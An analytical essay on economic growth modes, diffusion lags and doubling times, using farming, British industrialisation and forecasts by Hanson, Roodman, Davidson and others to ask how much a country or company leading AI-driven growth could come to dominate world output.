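# Diffusion lag, doubling time and whether AI-driven growth would stay where it starts

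## What would it mean for a new kind of growth to stay local?

Economic growth has sped up greatly at least twice in human history, once with farming and again with industry. A few groups took up farming first, Britain industrialised first, and in each case the early starters grew faster than everyone else until others learned to do the same. Some economists and AI researchers think machines that can do most human work could cause a third speed-up. They disagree about whether the place where it began would pull ahead only modestly or end up with most of the world's output. Much of that disagreement is about how fast the leader's economy would double and how long everyone else would take to start.

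An economy grows exponentially when it expands by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time is how long its output takes to double. A country that produces 100 units a year and grows at 7 percent will produce about 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 800 after thirty. If a neighbour also starts at 100 but doesn't begin growing at 7 percent until ten years later, its economy will stay about half the size of the leader's for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

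### Hanson's growth modes

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for engineers, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson divided human history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. For the hunting era he used population, reasoning that people then lived close to subsistence and extra output mostly turned into extra people. For later periods he used estimates of world output by the economic historians Bradford DeLong and Angus Maddison. The doubling times and counts of doublings below are Hanson's, and the yearly rates are converted from his doubling times.

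| Growth mode | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% | 10 by 2008 |
| Possible next mode | a week to a month | 4,000-fold or more | unknown |

The last row is Hanson's extrapolation of what would follow if the earlier pattern repeated. Each new mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and each changeover took less time than a single doubling of the old mode. Hanson suggested human-level machine intelligence as a possible cause of the next changeover, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, whereas an improvement confined to one small sector could not raise total income much.

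The statistical work behind this comes from Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which fitted a combination of steady exponential growth modes to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Simply adding the modes required four of them, and one, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. Hanson therefore combined the old mode's output x and the new mode's output y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). This is an ordinary sum when a = 1, while a larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Three modes were then enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best single accelerating curve. In this fit, the switch to farming was sharp (a = 2.4) and the switch to industry was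 extremely gradual (a = 0.094).

That slow switch probably explains why the 2008 article's doubling time of "a week to a month" is shorter than its own inputs would give. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. But in the version of the model that Hanson preferred, the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and the observed 15 years reflects a world still partway through the transition. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives roughly nine days to five and a half weeks.

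Figures other than 15 years are also reasonable for the current doubling time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson puts the recent doubling time of individual countries at roughly 30 years. These differences are small compared with a sixtyfold jump, but they can double or halve any ratio with the doubling time as its denominator.

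### Separate modes or one long acceleration?

Other people read the same history as a single acceleration. On their account a larger population has more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports a still larger population. The growth rate therefore rises with the size of the economy, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists call this superexponential growth; "accelerating growth" is the plainer name. Roodman writes the relation as

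growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, it accelerates. From data since 10,000 BCE he estimates B at 0.55, which means that every doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Projected forward, his curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Output cannot really become infinite, and Roodman takes the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, with collapse as one of the possibilities.

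In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence of such a trend. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the older figures are too poor to show whether it had been rising for thousands of years before that. As far as he could tell, one influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change fits at least as well, partly because farming and industrial societies differed in many ways besides size, including their energy sources, schooling and laws.

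The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a reply beneath the essay that unreliable data also weaken the case for separate growth modes, because the belief in distinct revolutions rests on the same sort of guesswork. He added that three exponentials should fit better than one accelerating curve because they have more adjustable parameters, but that they fit the relatively good data since 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of clean exponentials, and that population figures for most of the world are guesses even after 1500.

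In the same exchange, Roodman reported that when he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, world output in 1820 was well above the prediction. The model put the odds of output that high at about one in ten. He now finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, but he still objects to Hanson's version, in which every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago at a scale too small to measure. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor.

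The existing figures probably cannot settle whether growth comes in separate modes or accelerates continuously. Neither reading rules out another speed-up, and Garfinkel thinks that someone who believed in separate jumps and reasoned only from the two past ones should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Which reading is right affects how to count a leader's gains. If growth comes in modes, the leader's doubling time settles down and one number can describe it. If growth accelerates continuously, the doubling time keeps shrinking while the followers wait to begin, so the leader completes more doublings than its initial pace would suggest.

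### Local in what sense?

Christiano also remarked that world growth can appear to jump when a small group that has long grown faster than everyone else becomes big enough to noticeably affect the world total. If past transitions happened this way, each began as local growth and showed up in the world figures only later.

How long a new kind of growth stays local depends on the diffusion lag, the time between when the leader starts growing this way and when followers do. If one country industrialises in 1800 and its neighbour in 1830, the lag is thirty years. Two other quantities are easy to confuse with it. Adoption intensity is how heavily a country uses a technology once it has it. A country may own a few steam engines for decades without having an industrial economy. The clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. It equals the diffusion lag if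 both started at the same level and the follower takes the same path at the same speed. It shrinks if the follower moves faster by copying, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

"Local" can describe where people produce the output, who owns it, or who controls the technology behind it. In the industrial era the three often coincided, but Davidson describes a case in which they differ. AI systems built in the United States instruct workers in German factories, who use existing machines to make new kinds of robots. The production happens in Germany and counts toward German GDP, but who gets the profit depends on competition. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, whereas if several companies compete, the German firms that supply the workers and machines might keep most of it. The American companies might also keep control of the technology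 by telling their AIs not to help anyone abroad copy it. Production could then grow worldwide while ownership and control remained highly concentrated.

Hanson's June 2008 blog post *History of Transition Inequality* uses another measure, comparing early and late adopters in past transitions mainly by their number of descendants. He remarks that Western Europe gained more from industry in GDP than in descendants. A judgment of how unequal a transition was can therefore depend a good deal on whether the author counts output or descendants. Output is the measure that suits a comparison of doubling times, so "local" on its own will refer here to where production takes place.

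Whether growth stays local also depends on whether the leader is taken to be a country or a region. Hanson's follow-up post, *Outside View of Singularity*, gives the example of the Industrial Revolution. Britain began it but gained only a small, short-lived advantage over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a substantial and lasting one over outsiders.

For AI, the possible leaders are a company, a country, or a bloc of countries that trade with each other and keep others out. A company can lose its lead to a domestic rival without its country falling behind, and a country can lose its lead to an ally without their bloc falling behind. Each therefore has its own diffusion lag. Each also has its own starting share, meaning its share of world output when the new mode of growth begins. By Forethought's figures, the United States produces about a quarter of world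 output, and the United States and its allies together produce more than half. Any single company would start with a far smaller share.

These distinctions were already blurred in 2011, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. "Control" might have meant output, ownership or command of the technology, and the first mover might have been anything from a nation to a single AI in somebody's basement, a case Hanson had dismissed in 2008.

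### The lag ratio

The lag ratio is the diffusion lag divided by the leader's doubling time. It gives the number of times the leader doubles before the new growth starts anywhere else. If the ratio is well below one, the growth spreads before the leader has gained much. If it is several or more, the leader multiplies its size relative to everyone else and may come to produce most of the world's output, depending on its starting share.

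How much growth fits into a lag therefore depends on the economy's doubling time. Thirty years is a thirtieth of a doubling at the farming pace, two doublings at Hanson's industrial pace, and 360 doublings in an economy that doubles every month. We shouldn't expect lags to remain thirty years long in an economy growing that fast, but whether they shrink in proportion to doubling times is the hardest thing to establish.

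The parts of this test come from three authors. Hanson wrote in 2008 that a first mover's advantage lasts until others find similar innovations, and he considered whether this period might be a fixed ratio of a doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, argued in 2019 that a lead of a given number of years is worth more when growth is faster, though he later concluded that his argument contained a big mistake. Davidson asked in a 2025 essay whether one country could outgrow the world, and he treated the spread of technology to other countries as the most serious objection. He also comes closest to using the ratio, in an appendix where a company doubles its physical capital every month and has nine months, or nine doublings, before its rivals catch up. None of the three presented the ratio as a general test for comparing farming, industry and AI.

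## How does the ratio decide how much the leader gains?

Suppose one country produces 25 units of output a year and the rest of the world produces 75. The country enters a new growth mode and its output starts doubling every year, while everyone else's stays flat for two years before doing the same. After those two years, the country produces 100 units and the others still produce 75. From then on both double every year, to 200 and 150, then 400 and 300, so their relative size stops changing. The head start of two doublings took the country from a third of the size of the rest to four thirds, making it four times as large relative to everyone else.

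If a leader has doubling time T and the diffusion lag is D, the leader's size relative to the others is multiplied by 2^(D/T). This assumes that the others stand still during the lag and then grow at the leader's pace.

In practice the others would keep growing in the old mode while they waited. If their old doubling time is T0, they complete D/T0 doublings during the lag, and the leader's gain falls to

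2^(D/T − D/T0).

In the example, a world that doubles every 20 years would grow from 75 to about 80 during the two-year lag, so the leader would gain a factor of 3.7 instead of 4. This correction is small whenever the new growth mode is much faster than the old one. After a sixtyfold jump, the figure Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article gives for industry, it removes less than 2 percent of the leader's doublings. But if the leader grows only twice as fast as everyone else, it removes half of them.

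Latham-Proença (2026) derives an equivalent formula, e^(B × D), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on how far AI could leave poor countries behind. The formula comes from a model in which machines gradually take over the tasks that make up an economy. B is the extra yearly growth that AI brings once the change is complete, and D is the delay in years. The note compares two versions of the same developing economy, one that gets the extra growth immediately and one that gets it ten years late. With 16 percentage points of extra growth, the first ends up 4.95 times as rich as the second. Counting doublings gives about the same answer. An economy growing at 18 percent a year doubles about every 3.9 years, and one growing at 2 percent doubles about every 35. In ten years, the faster economy doubles 2.6 times and the slower one 0.3 times. The difference is 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3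 is about 5.

The followers in these examples never fall further behind in time. In the companion post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença compares them to Tour de France riders who reach a downhill stretch a few seconds apart. The seconds between them stay the same, but the metres grow as each rider speeds up. Kokotajlo used two identical cars accelerating onto a highway to make the same point in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he retracted his 2019 argument. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.)

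If a follower repeats the leader's path exactly D years later, the leader's gain at any moment is its own growth over the past D years divided by the growth the old mode would have produced in that time. This still holds when the leader's doubling time changes.

### Small ratios and starting shares

The leader's gain rises smoothly with the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. Ignoring old-mode growth, a ratio of 0.1 raises the leader's relative size by 7 percent, 0.5 by 41 percent, 1 by 100 percent and 2 by 300 percent. A ratio of one is just a convenient marker for the point where the leader's relative size doubles. Even a gain of 41 percent on all its rivals combined would be a very good result for a country.

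Whether a gain is enough to make the leader dominant depends on its starting share. Call that share a. The leader begins at a/(1 − a) times the size of everyone else, so it overtakes them once its relative size has grown by a factor of more than (1 − a)/a. It therefore ends up with more than half of world output if

D/T > log2((1 − a)/a),

where log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1. To allow for old-mode growth, subtract D/T0 from the left-hand side. The table applies this to five starting shares and adds the doublings needed for 90 percent of world output.

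| Starting share | Share after one doubling of relative size | Doublings needed to reach half | Doublings needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 18% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 2% | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10.0 | 13.1 |

For small shares, starting ten times smaller adds only about 3.3 doublings. A company with 0.1 percent of world output starts 250 times smaller than a country with 25 percent, but needs only about six times as many doublings to reach half of world output.

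The country in the opening example starts with roughly the United States' share of world output. If its output doubles every year, the rest of the world's doubles every 20 years, and the lag is two years, it ends up with 55 percent of world output. Shortening the lag to six months reduces that to 32 percent. If the lag stays at two years but the leader's output takes ten years to double, it ends up with 26 percent, barely more than it had at the start.

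In an example from Forethought, Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, an assumption he calls generous. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, which the company would need 8.6 doublings to match. If its capital doubles every month and its monopoly lasts nine more months, it reaches $512 trillion, or 56 percent of the world total, assuming the rest of the world's stock stays fixed.

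This result is very sensitive to both inputs. If the monopoly ends a month earlier, the firm has $256 trillion and a 39 percent share. If its capital doubles every two months instead of every month, it has about $23 trillion and a 5 percent share. With a doubling time of one year, Davidson's original estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it has $1.7 trillion and a share below 0.5 percent. An actor that starts small needs many doublings, and an error in the doubling time affects each one. Forecasts about a single company will therefore be much less reliable than forecasts about a large country, even with equally good estimates of D and T.

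Passing half of world output changes nothing for a leader under steady exponential growth, but it matters if larger economies grow faster, as they do in Davidson's main scenario. In that scenario, a United States with 25 percent of world output could not pull away alone, because the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it as a bloc. A country with more than half could stop trading and still outgrow the rest of the world.

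### Which way the errors push

The formula rests on several simplifications. Some of them exaggerate the leader's gain and others understate it.

| Assumption | What may happen instead | The leader's actual gain is then |
|---|---|---|
| All followers start on the same date | They start at different dates around the same average | smaller |
| Followers switch to the new mode at once | They take longer to switch than the leader did | larger |
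| Followers then match the leader's pace | Copying lets them grow faster | smaller, and shrinking |
| | They never reach the leader's pace | larger, and still growing |
| Countries do not trade | The leader's exports become cheaper | probably smaller |
| The leader's doubling time is constant | It shortens during the lag | larger |
| | It lengthens during the lag | smaller |
| Everyone uses the technology equally heavily | Followers use it less | larger |

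When followers differ, the leader's gain depends most on the lags of the larger and quicker ones. Suppose the leader doubles every year and followers don't grow until they start. If they all started after two years, the leader would gain a factor of 4. If half start after one year and half after three, the average lag is still two years, but the leader gains only a factor of 3.2, because the early starters end up four times as large as the late ones and make up most of the followers' output.

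A whole economy also doesn't change over on one date. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, built a growth model around the spread of 25 major technologies since the late eighteenth century, from the mule spindle to the internet. They simulated what happens when growth at the technological frontier rises from 0.2 to 2 percent a year. A country with the average adoption lag of 44 years needed 117 years to close half the gap between its output and the new growth path, compared with about 14 years in standard growth models. Part of the delay is the wait for new technologies to arrive, and the rest is the time they take to grow from a tiny part of the economy into most of it.

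A gradual transition to faster growth need not change the leader's final gain if the leader and followers both go through it. In Latham-Proença's main scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to reach their full growth rate, and the followers start ten years later. The gap keeps widening until year 25 but still ends at a factor of 4.95. Anyone who measured the gap when the followers started would underestimate its final size.

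Unequal use of a technology causes a different problem, because no choice of D can represent it. In Comin and Mestieri Ferrer's model, a country's long-run productivity is proportional to

i × e^(g(t − D)),

where i is adoption intensity, g is the growth rate of frontier technology and t is the date. (Their D runs from a technology's invention, so the diffusion lag between two countries is the difference between their two values.) A country that starts on time but has half the leader's intensity has half the leader's productivity for as long as the difference lasts. It is as far behind as a country that uses everything fully but starts one productivity doubling late. In their data, the average country's intensity was 54 percent of the Western level.

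Their simulation is a useful check on the lag formula. With adoption lags and intensities fixed at their 1820 levels, when non-Western lags were 49 years longer, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.3-fold by 2000. Putting the same lag and growth rates into the formula gives 2.4. They then let the lags shrink as they did historically but kept intensity fixed. The gap widened to 2.1 during the nineteenth century and had almost returned to its pre-industrial level by 2000. When they also included the widening difference in intensity, the gap grew 3.2-fold, reasonably close to the 3.9-fold increase in the historical figures. So diffusion lags explain the early divergence well, but a forecast based on lags alone would have missed most of the gap that remained in 2000.

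Trade probably reduces the leader's gain. A country that grows unusually fast has to sell more of whatever it specialises in, which lowers the price of its exports relative to its imports. Foreign buyers therefore receive part of the benefit. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, estimate that one percentage point of faster growth goes with a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in this relative price. They also show that this effect can keep countries' relative incomes stable even if no technology spreads between them. How much a leader loses this way depends on how much of its output it exports, and an estimate from ordinary growth rates may not hold for an economy that doubles every year.

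Latham-Proença left trade out of the model and expects trade to help poor countries only modestly. If robots can do factory work, manufacturing becomes more competitive in the leading economies, and demand for poor countries' exports would grow mainly in minerals, energy and tourism. Investors might also move their money to the leading economies, where returns are higher. Interest rates in poor countries would then rise, which could slow even their old-mode growth.

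The assumption of a constant doubling time may be wrong in either direction. Accelerating growth increases the leader's gain, but if the fast growth later fades, the gain fades too, because the leader slows down first while the followers continue through the fast phase D years behind it. This happens even if no follower ever grows faster than the leader once did. Forethought describes a similar outcome in which the leader reaches the limits of technology, stops growing and watches the others catch up. The factor of 2^(D/T − D/T0) is permanent only if the new growth mode lasts.

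The formula also lets D and T vary independently, but Latham-Proença considers the combination of very fast growth and a long lag "internally strained", because the falling machine costs that speed up the leader's growth also let everyone else afford automation sooner.

### Followers who catch up

The assumption that followers only match the leader's pace is the main reason the leader's gain looks permanent. Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, simulated a simple model without this assumption, in which countries begin modern growth at different dates and technology diffuses from those ahead to those behind. All start with the same stagnant income. One takes off, and the others follow over the next two centuries. Once a country has taken off, it grows at the leader's rate plus an amount that rises with the income gap between them, so latecomers grow fastest just after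 they start and slow down as they catch up.

Until a follower takes off, Lucas's model gives the same result as the lag formula. If the leader grows at 2 percent a year, a country that takes off a century later is about seven times poorer when it does. Under the lag formula, it would stay seven times poorer permanently. In Lucas's model, the gap is widest at that point and then closes almost completely. The lag ratio therefore determines how large the leader's advantage gets, and the speed of catching up determines how long it lasts.

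Suppose the gap between a country and the leader, counted in doublings of output, halves every 30 years. A country two doublings behind has a quarter of the leader's output. After 30 years it is one doubling behind and has half, and after 60 years it is half a doubling behind and has 71 percent. If the leader doubles every 30 years, most of its lead is gone within two or three doublings. A leader that doubles every year would complete 30 doublings before the gap halved. Catch-up growth will limit a very fast leader's lead only if copying also speeds up.

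Lucas found that the simulation matched observed trends in world growth and relative incomes well, but individual countries fit it less well. Latham-Proença's post opens with Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, objected that Mali is no exception and that many countries never completed the earlier industrial revolutions. Much of the world still lacks full access to electricity and effective use of computers. Andersen added that the few countries that did reach the frontier started by selling goods made with cheap labour, and that AI could close this route by automating the same work. Latham-Proença concedes that it is probably too optimistic to assume every follower eventually gets the full boost.

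Japan rose and Mali declined relative to Britain in the same industrial era, so it isn't safe to assume that every follower will catch up or that every follower will fall permanently behind. The leader's share of world output depends most on whether the large followers catch up. China's growth reduced the Western share far more than Mali's lack of growth could raise it.

### Does a new mode favour its origin only when the ratio exceeds one?

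A convenient rule would be that a new growth mode favours the place where it began only if the lag ratio exceeds one. This is a strong claim, because a single case of an origin that benefits at a ratio of one or less would refute it.

A leader with a ratio of 0.5 gains 41 percent on everyone else, which is a counterexample to the rule. Taking "favours" to mean ending up with most of the world's output would not make the rule correct, because the critical ratio would then depend on the starting share and be one only by coincidence. A country that starts with 40 percent of world output needs a ratio of about 0.6, and one that starts with 1 percent needs 6.6.

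An origin can also benefit in ways the formula does not cover. A country with a brief military advantage could conquer territory and keep it after its rivals had learned the same technology. Forethought considers a peaceful version, in which a country uses a temporary lead to claim the rest of the solar system's resources. This could make the lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether the country could take more of these resources than its share of world output would suggest. If it could, even a low ratio might lead to lasting dominance.

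The origin could also gain less visibly, through ownership. Its investors could buy factories and land abroad while they were temporarily richer. Production would then spread quickly, giving a low ratio, but much of the profit would go back to the origin. Lasting differences in how heavily countries use the technology can have a similar effect on output itself. If every country starts on the same day but the origin uses the technology twice as heavily, the ratio is zero and the origin still gains more output.

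A ratio above one doesn't always favour the origin either. The leader's own firms might build factories abroad years before foreign firms could copy the technology. The lag before production starts abroad would then be short, even though the lag before foreigners master the technology is long. The ratio has to use the production lag when the question is where output is located, and the mastery lag when the question is who controls the technology.

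The place that invents a technology may also not be the first to grow with it. In his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson argues that where the technology originates matters less than people in the industry tend to think. He expects more of the advantage to go to places that have the key inputs and strong demand for what the new mode produces. Laws that can change quickly may matter most, because a transformation that takes about five years would run into many existing rules. If a country invented the decisive machines but spent years debating whether to permit them, a more permissive neighbour could start growing first, and a high ratio would then favour that neighbour.

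This rule assumes that followers match the leader's pace and intensity once they start, and that neither side takes or buys what belongs to the other. Under those conditions, a leader that starts with a share a of the world's output ends up producing most of it only if D/T − D/T0 exceeds log2((1 − a)/a).

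## What were the ratios for farming and for industry?

Early farming sites in Europe get steadily younger with distance from the Near East, so archaeologists can estimate farming's diffusion lag from radiocarbon dates. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, used dates from 735 sites in Europe, Anatolia and the Near East. They measured each site's distance from 35 possible starting points and fitted straight lines to distance and age. The best fits place the origin around north-east Syria, northern Mesopotamia and south-east Turkey, and the slopes imply that farming spread at 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. It kept roughly that pace across the continent and took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe.

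Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov (2014), in *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia*, found that farming also spread east towards the Indus Valley, at an average of about 0.65 km a year. At such speeds, the lag depends mostly on how far the follower lives from the origin. At 1 km a year, a community 500 km away would have waited about 500 years, and one 3,000 km away about 3,000. The Near East was only one of several places where farming began independently, so these lags describe one leader and its neighbours.

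None of these archaeologists calculated a lag ratio. With Hanson's doubling time of 900 years for the farming era, a lag of 3,000 years is 3.3 doublings, so the place where farming began would have grown tenfold relative to the far edge of Europe. For a place halfway between them, the ratio is 1.7 and the relative gain is a little over threefold. Growth among foragers hardly changes these figures, because it had a doubling time of about 250,000 years.

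### Why 900 years is a poor doubling time

Hanson's 900-year doubling time is an average for the whole world, including regions that farming had not yet reached. The formula requires the leader's doubling time, which was far shorter for early farmers with spare land. Pinhasi and colleagues take an initial growth rate of 2.9 to 3.5 percent a year from anthropological studies, which means the population doubled every 20 to 24 years.

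Dividing 3,000 years by that doubling time gives a ratio of 125 to 150, which is absurd as a count of actual doublings, because two people whose numbers doubled 125 times would have more than 10^37 descendants. The fast rate applies only until the land fills up. The model in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) starts with farmers living at twenty times the density of hunter-gatherers. A population needs only 4.3 doublings to grow twentyfold, which takes about a century at the initial rate and perhaps two if growth slows as the land fills.

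More seriously, the 900-year figure partly measures the lag itself. If farming spread outwards in a circle across a flat plain at a steady speed, with the same output from every farmed square kilometre, total output would take about 410 years to double from year 1,000 and about 1,240 years from year 3,000. Hanson's figure falls within that range, even though every village on the plain would have filled its land within a century or two.

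On this plain, the time since the start divided by the current doubling time is always 2.4, whether the front moves at 1 km a year or 100. Almost any steady spread would therefore produce a ratio of about 3, so the ratio is very weak evidence of how much the leader gained. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's 3.3, although the circle can't fully explain that number, since his farming era continued for thousands of years after farmers had reached the Atlantic.

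Farming looks more like a series of short local booms than one long period of steady growth. Each region went through about four fast doublings and then slowed. Farming spread at 1 km a year, so the boom at the origin was over before farming had travelled much more than one or two hundred kilometres.

### Who became Europe's farmers?

If incoming farmers settled a region at twenty times the density of the local foragers, and the foragers neither learned to farm nor died out, the farmers would make up about 95 percent of the population. If the foragers quickly took up farming too, the newcomers' share would be much lower. The ancestry of later Europeans therefore gives a rough check on how much the first farmers gained.

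In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson wrote that about 20 to 50 percent of the population after the transition came from invading farmer groups in Europe, Africa and Bali. The rest came from locals who had learned the new techniques "fast enough to survive". For Europe, this was a fair reading of the genetics of the time. Three years earlier, Pinhasi and colleagues had listed estimates of about 20 percent from DNA inherited through mothers and 22 percent from the Y chromosome. A second team had reanalysed the Y-chromosome data and got 50 to 65 percent. Researchers inferred all of these estimates from the DNA of living people.

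According to *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, ancient DNA has since confirmed that crops and livestock arrived in Europe with a new population from north-western Anatolia, although regional studies show a more complicated pattern. LaPolice and colleagues cite ancient-DNA evidence that early-farmer ancestry exceeded 75 percent across Neolithic Europe. Hanson's range is therefore too low for Europe, though this evidence doesn't apply to Africa or Bali. Living Europeans carry only 10 to 15 percent hunter-gatherer ancestry, but they are a less direct guide because later migrations mixed their ancestry further.

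LaPolice and colleagues also tested how much copying is consistent with these figures. They simulated individuals who move, have children, compete for land and sometimes learn farming from their neighbours, and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In the simulation that matched best, farmers and hunter-gatherers very rarely married each other, and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer to farming in any year.

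Even a little more copying would have clearly reduced the incoming farmers' share of ancestry. In the simplest version of LaPolice and colleagues' model, that share falls below half once the learning rate reaches about 0.1 per generation, presumably because foragers who take up farming near the frontier have as many surviving children as other farmers, and those children help settle the next stretch of land. LaPolice and colleagues therefore warn that a spread driven mainly by migration need not replace most of the local ancestry. In Europe it did, which suggests that copying was very rare.

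Pinhasi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the speed of the spread alone. A model of migrating farmers predicts 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, close to the observed pace, and they knew of no model of pure copying that could match that pace. But in the newer simulations, realistic amounts of copying barely change the speed of the front, so the ancestry data are much stronger evidence.

The people nearest the origin of farming did better. Local hunter-gatherers in Anatolia took up farming early themselves, and the way of life that then spread into Europe was largely theirs. Most foragers farther away never adopted farming, because farmers settled their land first.

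Farming spread across Europe, and the hills of south-east Turkey, where it started, gained no lasting dominance. But the descendants of the first farmers and their Anatolian neighbours took over most of the continent. The lag formula assumes that followers eventually start growing too, so it describes the spread of farming to new places much better than the expansion of the early farmers' descendants.

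### Britain's own pace

For industry, the world average is misleading in the opposite direction. The doubling times and shares in the table below are calculated from the output totals in Angus Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*.

| Period | UK doubling time (years) | World doubling time (years) | UK share of world output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 104 | 340 | 2.9% |
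| 1700–1820 | 68 | 133 | 5.2% |
| 1820–1870 | 34 | 75 | 9.1% |
| 1870–1913 | 37 | 33 | 8.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 59 | 38 | 6.5% |
| 1950–1973 | 24 | 15 | 4.2% |
| 1973–1998 | 35 | 23 | 3.3% |

The world economy grew fast enough to double in 15 years only between 1950 and 1973, when Japan and many other followers were growing faster than any leader ever had. Britain didn't match that pace in any of these periods. While Britain led, its output doubled every 68 years at first and later every 34.

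The early figures are rough, and total output is an imperfect sign of industrialization. By Maddison's estimates, China's output nearly tripled between 1700 and 1820, doubling every 82 years, not much slower than Britain's. China had no industrial revolution in that period, and its output presumably rose mostly because its population grew.

### When did the followers start?

Maddison's figures for this period are decades apart, so they can only place a country's takeoff within a range of years. Belgium and Germany grew by a little under 0.6 percent a year from 1700 to 1820 and by 2 percent or slightly more from 1820 to 1870. France's growth rose less, from 0.5 to 1.3 percent. The United States was already growing at 4 percent after 1820, although immigration and newly settled land account for much of that. Japan's growth rose from 0.4 percent before 1870 to 2.4 percent afterwards.

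China and India started far later. China's output in 1950 was only 5 percent above its 1820 level, and India's had merely doubled. From 1950 to 1973, China's output grew by 4.9 percent a year and India's by 3.5 percent.

Britain's starting date is also debatable. Counting from 1770, the lag was 50 to 100 years for Belgium and Germany, about 100 for Japan and about 180 for China and India. *British Economic Growth and Development* reports that other countries were beginning to emulate Britain's Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century, which is near the later end of the range for the early followers. Britain's bans on exporting machinery may have lengthened these delays somewhat.

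Britain's output doubled 0.7 times between 1770 and 1820, assuming steady growth between Maddison's dates, and another 1.5 times by 1870. The lag ratio for Belgium and Germany is therefore between 0.7 and 2.2. For China and India it is about 4. If we instead used the world doubling time of 15 years, a lag of 50 to 100 years would give 3.3 to 6.7 doublings, and Britain's output would have grown 10 to 100 times relative to its neighbours', far more than it actually did.

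### Does the formula predict Britain's gain?

Given everyone's actual growth rates, the formula would simply return the actual result, so a fairer test assumes that the rest of the world kept to its 1500 to 1700 pace, doubling about every 350 years, until it started to industrialise in 1870. In the century after 1770, Britain then gains 2.2 doublings while the rest of the world gains about 0.3. The formula therefore predicts that Britain's size relative to everyone else should rise 3.8-fold.

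In Maddison's figures it rose about 2.4-fold. The prediction is too high mainly because, by 1870, Belgium and Germany had been growing about as fast as Britain for some time, and the United States considerably faster. Outside industry, the old mode also grew faster than it had before 1700 because of population growth.

The formula is much more accurate about whether Britain could come to dominate world output. Britain produced about 4 percent of world output in 1770, so it needed roughly 4.5 doublings relative to everyone else to produce half. It had completed just over one when its share peaked at about 9 percent, and the share then declined for more than a century.

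Davidson uses a more impressive number in his Forethought essay, where he writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. A Forethought footnote puts Britain's share at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900. Maddison's series shows much the same increase, from 1.1 percent in 1500 to 9.1 percent in 1870.

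But the series begins more than two centuries before British industry did, and Britain's share had already grown two and a half times by 1700. If we count only the gain made after a growth mode began, the gain to apply to the United States is closer to 2.4 than to 8, and its share would rise from 25 percent to about 44. Counting from 1700 would give 53 percent. Davidson's larger claim, that a leading country might pass half of world output, holds only with the earlier of these two starting dates.

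### Britain or Western Europe?

Maddison's figures only partly support Hanson's view that Britain's advantage over its neighbours was small and short-lived. The British economy was 15 percent as large as the rest of Western Europe's in 1700, 37 percent in 1870, 33 percent in 1950 and 19 percent in 1998. Britain's relative size therefore grew about two and a half times, which is not a small gain. The gain took a century after its peak to fade, though nearly all of it was eventually lost.

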